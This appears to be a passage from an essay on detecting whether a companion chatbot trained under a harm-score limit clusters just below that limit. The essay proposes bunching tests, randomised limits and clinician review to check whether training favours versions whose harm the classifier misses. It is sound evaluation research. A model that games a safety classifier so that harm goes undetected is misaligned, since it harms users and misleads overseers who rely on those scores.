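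The French case also parallels the measurement claim. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-reporting of Firm Size Around Size-dependent Regulation Thresholds*, compared the headcounts that firms declared with payroll records. The gap at 50 employees was much smaller in the payroll records, which suggests that some firms under-reported their headcount rather than staying small. Part of the apparent response to the limit was therefore measurement error, concentrated just inside the threshold, where under-reporting benefited firms most.

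### A bunching test for an assistant

A similar test on a chatbot would need many trained versions, each with a harm score and a known limit. The quantity of interest is:

excess = versions observed just inside the limit − versions that a smooth curve predicts there

Suppose the companion chatbot company does 300 training runs, with different random settings and data mixtures, under a limit of 2 marked conversations per 1,000. A smooth curve fitted to the results far from the limit predicts 15 runs with harm between 1.8 and 2.0, and 14 between 2.0 and 2.2. If 75 runs finish in the first range and 3 in the second, there are 60 more runs just below the limit than predicted, and the distribution has the same shape as that of the French firms.

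The company must keep the runs it rejects. If it recorded only versions that met the limit, the number of runs would drop to zero above 2.0 even if the limit had no effect on training, though there would still be only about 15 runs just inside it. Studying only released models would also be a mistake, because a company that always picks the most engaging version that passes will tend to pick one near the limit, wherever most of its training runs end up.

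The company could get the best evidence by moving the limit to 1.5 for a randomly chosen half of the runs. If the limit causes the peak, the peak for those runs should move to just below 1.5. If it stays just below 2.0, something else is causing it, such as a style of reply that happens to produce that rate of marks. The experiment with the simulated robot hand was a small test of this kind, in which the quantity being limited settled at each of three limits.

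In practice, the rate is hard to measure precisely enough. With 12,000 conversations per version, chance alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of about 0.4 per 1,000, which would spread a narrow peak across the whole range of interest. The company would need about 800,000 conversations per version to reduce the standard deviation to 0.05 per 1,000. A classifier could score that many conversations with simulated users, but there would be too many for clinicians to read.

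Testing the measurement claim would still require clinicians, but they could review a smaller sample. They could compare versions trained under the limit with versions trained without it that had the same measured harm. If the clinicians found more true harm in the first group, training under the limit would have favoured versions whose harm the classifier missed.

A company that blocks individual replies with harm scores above 0.5 could run an easier test, because it has millions of replies from each model. It would compare the scores of replies from before and after training, including the blocked ones, and look for a new peak just below 0.5. It would also score replies from a model trained for equally long without the block, to check whether training shifts the scores anyway.

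OpenAI's published safety scores can't be used for any of these tests. They cover only a handful of released versions, with one figure per category and no pass mark, and the evaluations behind them change. OpenAI presumably has scores for the many candidates it builds for each update, along with any standard it applied to them.

Firms and carmakers are an imperfect guide to what such a test would find, because people foresee penalties. The owner of a French firm can read the law and decide not to hire a fiftieth employee without ever having paid the cost of doing so. A trained policy is shaped by the rewards and penalties in training and need not represent the limit. A new law can therefore change firm sizes before it takes effect, but a new limit doesn't affect a policy until someone retrains it.

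How the limit is enforced matters for the same reason. If a company checks harm only before release, the check doesn't affect training, so nothing pushes a single training run to finish near the pass mark. But the developers know the pass mark and can foresee a rejection. If they adjust the model after each failed check and stop as soon as it passes, released versions could cluster at the limit even though no training run used it.
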